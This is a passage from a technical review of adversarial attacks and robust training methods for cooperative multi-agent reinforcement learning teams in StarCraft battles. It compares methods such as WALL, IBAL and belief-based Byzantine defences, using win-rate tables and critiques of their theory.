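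WALL, the training method that accompanies the Wolfpack attack, starts from an ordinary QMIX team and trains it for another 3 million steps under that attack. The resulting teams won 99.4% of battles when not attacked, 93.6% against ROMANCE's attackers and 93.4% against Wolfpack. Teams trained with ROMANCE won 59.1% against Wolfpack, slightly less than teams trained with random disruptions (63.5%).

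WALL teams kept their ordinary skill, probably because the attack took up at most 16 steps of each training battle and the team practised normal play the rest of the time. They also learned to protect disrupted members. In 8m, healthy Marines moved in front of the first victim, and the team spread out vertically to disperse enemy fire.

### When members see different things

A team that concentrates its fire has to agree on a target, so an attacker could also disrupt it by making its members see the battle differently from one another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) tested this idea in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by making small changes to observations. Their Misalign attack needs access to the observations but not to the team's actions, rewards or networks.

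The attacker first trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, $o_{-i}$. If the agents see similar things, its error is small. The attacker then adds changes $\delta$, none larger than ε, that make the error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\| f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2$$

Observations from 1,000 steps of play were enough to train the network. Across 22 tasks, the attack often did as much harm as one that had learned to imitate the team's policy. On two StarCraft maps, it did nearly as much harm as an attack with full access to the team's networks. It remained strong when it altered the observations of only half the agents.

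The attack was especially harmful in foraging tasks where agents could collect food only if they all acted together. With ε = 0.2 on an 8 × 8 grid, episodes became 104% longer in this version and 52% longer in the ordinary version. When agents could see only two squares away, the increases were 139% and 32%.

These results fit the idea that disagreement alone can break cooperation, but they don't prove it, because a task that needs every agent also fails if one agent misreads its surroundings. Andam and colleagues did not run a control to isolate disagreement. Such a control could shift every agent's view of an object by the same amount in the same direction, which would mislead them all without making them disagree, and compare this with shifts of the same size in different directions.

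A second attack, Hadamard, has no access to the observations. It changes each agent's observation in a direction at right angles to the changes made to the others. It beat random noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but only barely on three of the six StarCraft maps. This may be partly because random changes are already almost at right angles to each other when observations have many features. The typical cosine of the angle between two random changes is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features in an observation. It is 0.26 for the 15 features in some foraging tasks and 0.06 for the 285 in the largest StarCraft map.

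### Cutting the team in two

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams against an attack on both observations and actions. At the start of each battle, their method (IBAL) randomly splits the team into a smaller group $G_1$ and a larger group $G_2$. It measures the influence between them as mutual information, which splits into two parts:

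$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t) = I(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t) + I(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the whole team's history. The first part is what one group can see of the other's actions, and the second is how closely the two groups' actions depend on each other.

The attack reduces the first part by setting to zero the features of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group, which makes the two groups largely invisible to each other. It reduces the second part by sometimes replacing the actions of $G_1$ with those that have the least estimated connection to the actions of $G_2$, which usually means retreating. The attack replaces actions more often as the team gets better at winning.

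The theory behind both parts has gaps. The second part of the formula should already be zero, since the choices of agents that act separately are independent given all their histories. The estimate can still be positive if the network that computes it misses some of the information in the histories. The proof for the first part assumes that knowing more can't increase mutual information. The earlier exclusive-or example disproves this, since one bit gives no information about the answer until the other is known. An attack that picks features one at a time can therefore leave information that only a combination of features carries. In the paper's tests on two small battles, the neglected terms were close to zero, so this may matter little in practice.

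The smaller group has at most one member in 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, and at most four in 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM. Its size can be zero, so between a fifth and a half of training battles have no attack. This gives the team regular practice in ordinary play, which Peng and colleagues' retraining lacked.

IBAL teams learned to keep fighting after the attack broke their formation. In the MMM scenario, when the attack drove the healer away, wounded members went to it, recovered and returned to the fight. IBAL also helped when it was used with MAPPO instead of QMIX. These teams won at least 95% of battles under the attack in three SMAC scenarios, while ordinary MAPPO teams won at most 11%. SMACv2, which varies the units and their starting positions, was harder. IBAL teams won 33% to 50% of battles there under attack, compared with 5% to 27% for the other methods tested.

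### How the trained teams compare

The IBAL experiments also included teams trained with the earlier methods. The table shows their average win rates over the six SMAC battles. ERNIE, which has no learned attacker, penalises a policy that changes sharply when an observation changes slightly.

| Training method | Members disrupted at once in training | No attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One member missing |
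|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | None | 97% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| ERNIE | None | 97% | 72% | 55% | 7% | 29% |
| ROMANCE | 1 | 98% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| WALL | 1, then 1 to 4 | 98% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| IBAL | Up to 1 or up to 4, depending on the battle | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

WALL shows that protection against one attack can carry over poorly to a new one. Its teams won 92% of battles against Wolfpack but between 0% and 26%, depending on the battle, when the interaction-breaking attack separated them. However, in 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, the interaction-breaking attack controls its victim at every step, while Wolfpack forces actions in only four or eight steps. Unfamiliarity may therefore not explain the whole drop, since some of it may be due to the longer attack.

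IBAL's protection carried over better. Its teams did 7 to 13 points worse than WALL's against Wolfpack in four of the six battles, but in most of those battles they still won far more often than teams trained with any of the remaining methods.

IBAL had a large advantage in the tests with missing members, which were new to all the teams in the table. In 8m with one Marine missing, its teams won 87% of battles and WALL's won 25%. Seven Marines can therefore usually beat eight, and ordinary teams lose because they fail to adjust. However, IBAL's teams had trained in a similar situation, because its attack hides teammates by setting their features to zero, which makes them appear to be absent.

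With two members missing, no method could win in 8m, 3m, 3s_vs_3z or 2s3z. The 8m result agrees with the earlier calculation for six Marines and strengthens the suspicion that Niu and colleagues' two-attacker experiment in 8m mostly measured how badly the team lost. Larger teams missing two members still won some games. IBAL teams won 71% in 1c3s5z and 58% in MMM, and WALL teams won 50% and 27%.

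Lee and colleagues report that hiding features completely made teams more robust than adding noise to the features did. In 8m, the version that hid features won 88% of games, compared with 78% for random noise and 39% for noise chosen to mislead. The paper describes this as a test with one member missing, but the full method's figures match its results under the interaction-breaking attack, so the label may be wrong.

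### Learning whom to trust

The methods so far prepare the team by disrupting its own members in planned ways. Li and colleagues took a different approach in their work on Byzantine robustness, which means robustness to members that may fail or turn hostile in any way. At the start of each battle, every member receives a hidden type, loyal or hostile, and the loyal members have to infer the types from what they see.

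Earlier methods trained a policy to do well on average over all possible types $\theta$. Li and colleagues' method replaces the fixed probabilities $p(\theta)$ with beliefs that change with an agent's history $H$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the hostile member's policy and $V_\theta$ the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$. The agent can then cooperate with members it trusts and guard against the one it suspects.

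Suppose a Marine knows that exactly one of its three teammates is hostile. A hostile teammate retreats in half of all steps and a loyal one in a tenth. If one teammate retreats twice in a row while the other two stay in place, the Marine's belief that this teammate is hostile should rise from 33% to 98%.

An exact calculation requires the other members' policies, which an agent doesn't have during a battle, so the method trains a network to estimate the types from the agent's history. The true types are known during training and can be used to correct the network's estimates. The hostile member and the team learn at the same time, but the hostile member learns faster so that it stays close to the most harmful response.

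In the battle of four Marines against three, Li and colleagues froze the trained team and then trained a new attacker for each position. The team earned close to the maximum reward and did as well as a version that knew who the attacker was. A version without beliefs sometimes retreated skilfully but split its fire between two enemies. The team's average reward in this battle was about 25% higher than that of the competing methods across learned attackers, members acting randomly, altered observations and attackers trained against other teams.

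Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the belief-based policy does at least as well as one with fixed probabilities, because the beliefs approach the truth. The proof doesn't guarantee this for a battle of finite length, and beliefs improve only when a hostile member behaves differently from a loyal one. An attacker could act normally until the decisive moment, much as Savcı's trained defector did.

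The experiments had one attacker per battle. Li and colleagues call handling several attackers a straightforward extension, but the number of possibilities to distinguish grows quickly. A loyal Marine in 8m has seven teammates, so there are seven possibilities with one attacker, 21 with two and 35 with three. Attackers that coordinate could also support each other's behaviour and make a loyal member look like the odd one out. It is unknown whether the method would cope with this.

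### Depending less on everyone

Another way to limit the damage is to make agents react less to each other in general. ERNIE's penalty for sharp reactions did this to some extent, but teams trained with it still won only 55% of battles against Wolfpack. The penalty covers only small changes in what an agent sees, and a hijacked teammate that walks away eventually causes a large one.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2025) introduces MIR3, which instead penalises the mutual information between an agent's history and its actions. MIR3 trains the team without any attacker, and the paper proves that the penalty maximises a lower bound on the team's robustness. With an extremely strong penalty, agents would act the same way whatever they saw, so no teammate could mislead them. But they also couldn't concentrate their fire or come to a teammate's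 aid, so the weight of the penalty has to balance robustness against cooperation.

A general penalty that makes an agent less responsive to all its teammates, loyal or hostile, partly conflicts with the use of beliefs, because the agent has to watch its teammates closely to find out whom to trust. But the penalty doesn't require the team to identify attackers, so the same principle applies when there are two.

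### What the guarantees cover

Yuan and colleagues prove that a team facing a fixed attacker is still solving an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so standard learning methods apply. WALL and IBAL rely on similar results. These theorems show that the training problem is well defined, but they don't bound how much the team could lose to a different attacker. In practice, the attacks in WALL and IBAL change as the team learns, because they depend on the team's values or behaviour.

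Li and colleagues' theory does include a worst-case attacker, and it shows that the best defence may need to be random, as in the two-site game, where a predictable defender always loses to attackers that can adapt. Teams trained with QMIX always take the action they value most, so new attackers could learn to exploit their predictability.

### New attackers, more attackers and less coordinated ones

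"Unseen" attacks in these experiments usually come from the same attack method run with a different random seed. They show whether a team has memorised particular attackers, but they are an easier test than new attackers trained against the finished team. Among the experiments in this section, only Li and colleagues' main test clearly used attackers trained that way.

The evidence on larger attacks mostly concerns their length. Yuan and colleagues trained teams for 2s3z with eight disruptions per battle and then varied the number:

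| Disruptions in the test | Ordinary QMIX | Population without a diversity goal | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.7% | 64.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 42.5% | 66.7% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 25.8% | 48.6% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 41.5% |

ROMANCE kept its lead, but its win rate fell by half with six more disruptions. The attacks still hit only one victim at a time, so this doesn't test how the team copes with more attackers.

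WALL's ablation varied the number of follow-up victims during training in 8m and MMM, then tested every team against the standard attack, which had three in 8m and four in MMM. Teams trained with only one follow-up victim did worse. In 8m, training with four also gave worse results than training with three, apparently because the team could no longer learn an effective response. Teams trained against the full Wolfpack attack still won 93.6% of battles against attackers that disrupt one member at a time. Training against attacks on several members thus seems to help against attacks on one, but the reverse works less well.

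Factors other than the number of victims also matter. In 3m, Wolfpack disrupts at most one team member per step, yet teams trained with ROMANCE won only 34.8% of games against it, compared with 85.8% against ROMANCE's own attackers.

A single planner also controls all the multi-victim attacks in training, so the attacks are perfectly coordinated during execution. The planner has access to the full state, controls every victim without delay and doesn't have to predict what another attacker will do. Separate attackers that act on their own observations might arrive at different times or obstruct each other. They would often do less harm, but they could also create situations that a planner never does, and a team that has adapted closely to the planner might handle those situations badly.

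Random disruptions are the closest available test of uncoordinated attacks. WALL teams won 95.9% of battles against them, but random actions are a weak substitute for attackers that each try to do harm. For a better test, an experimenter could train separate attackers that act on their own observations, give them the same number of disruptions as the planner, and compare how often the same team wins against them and against the planner.
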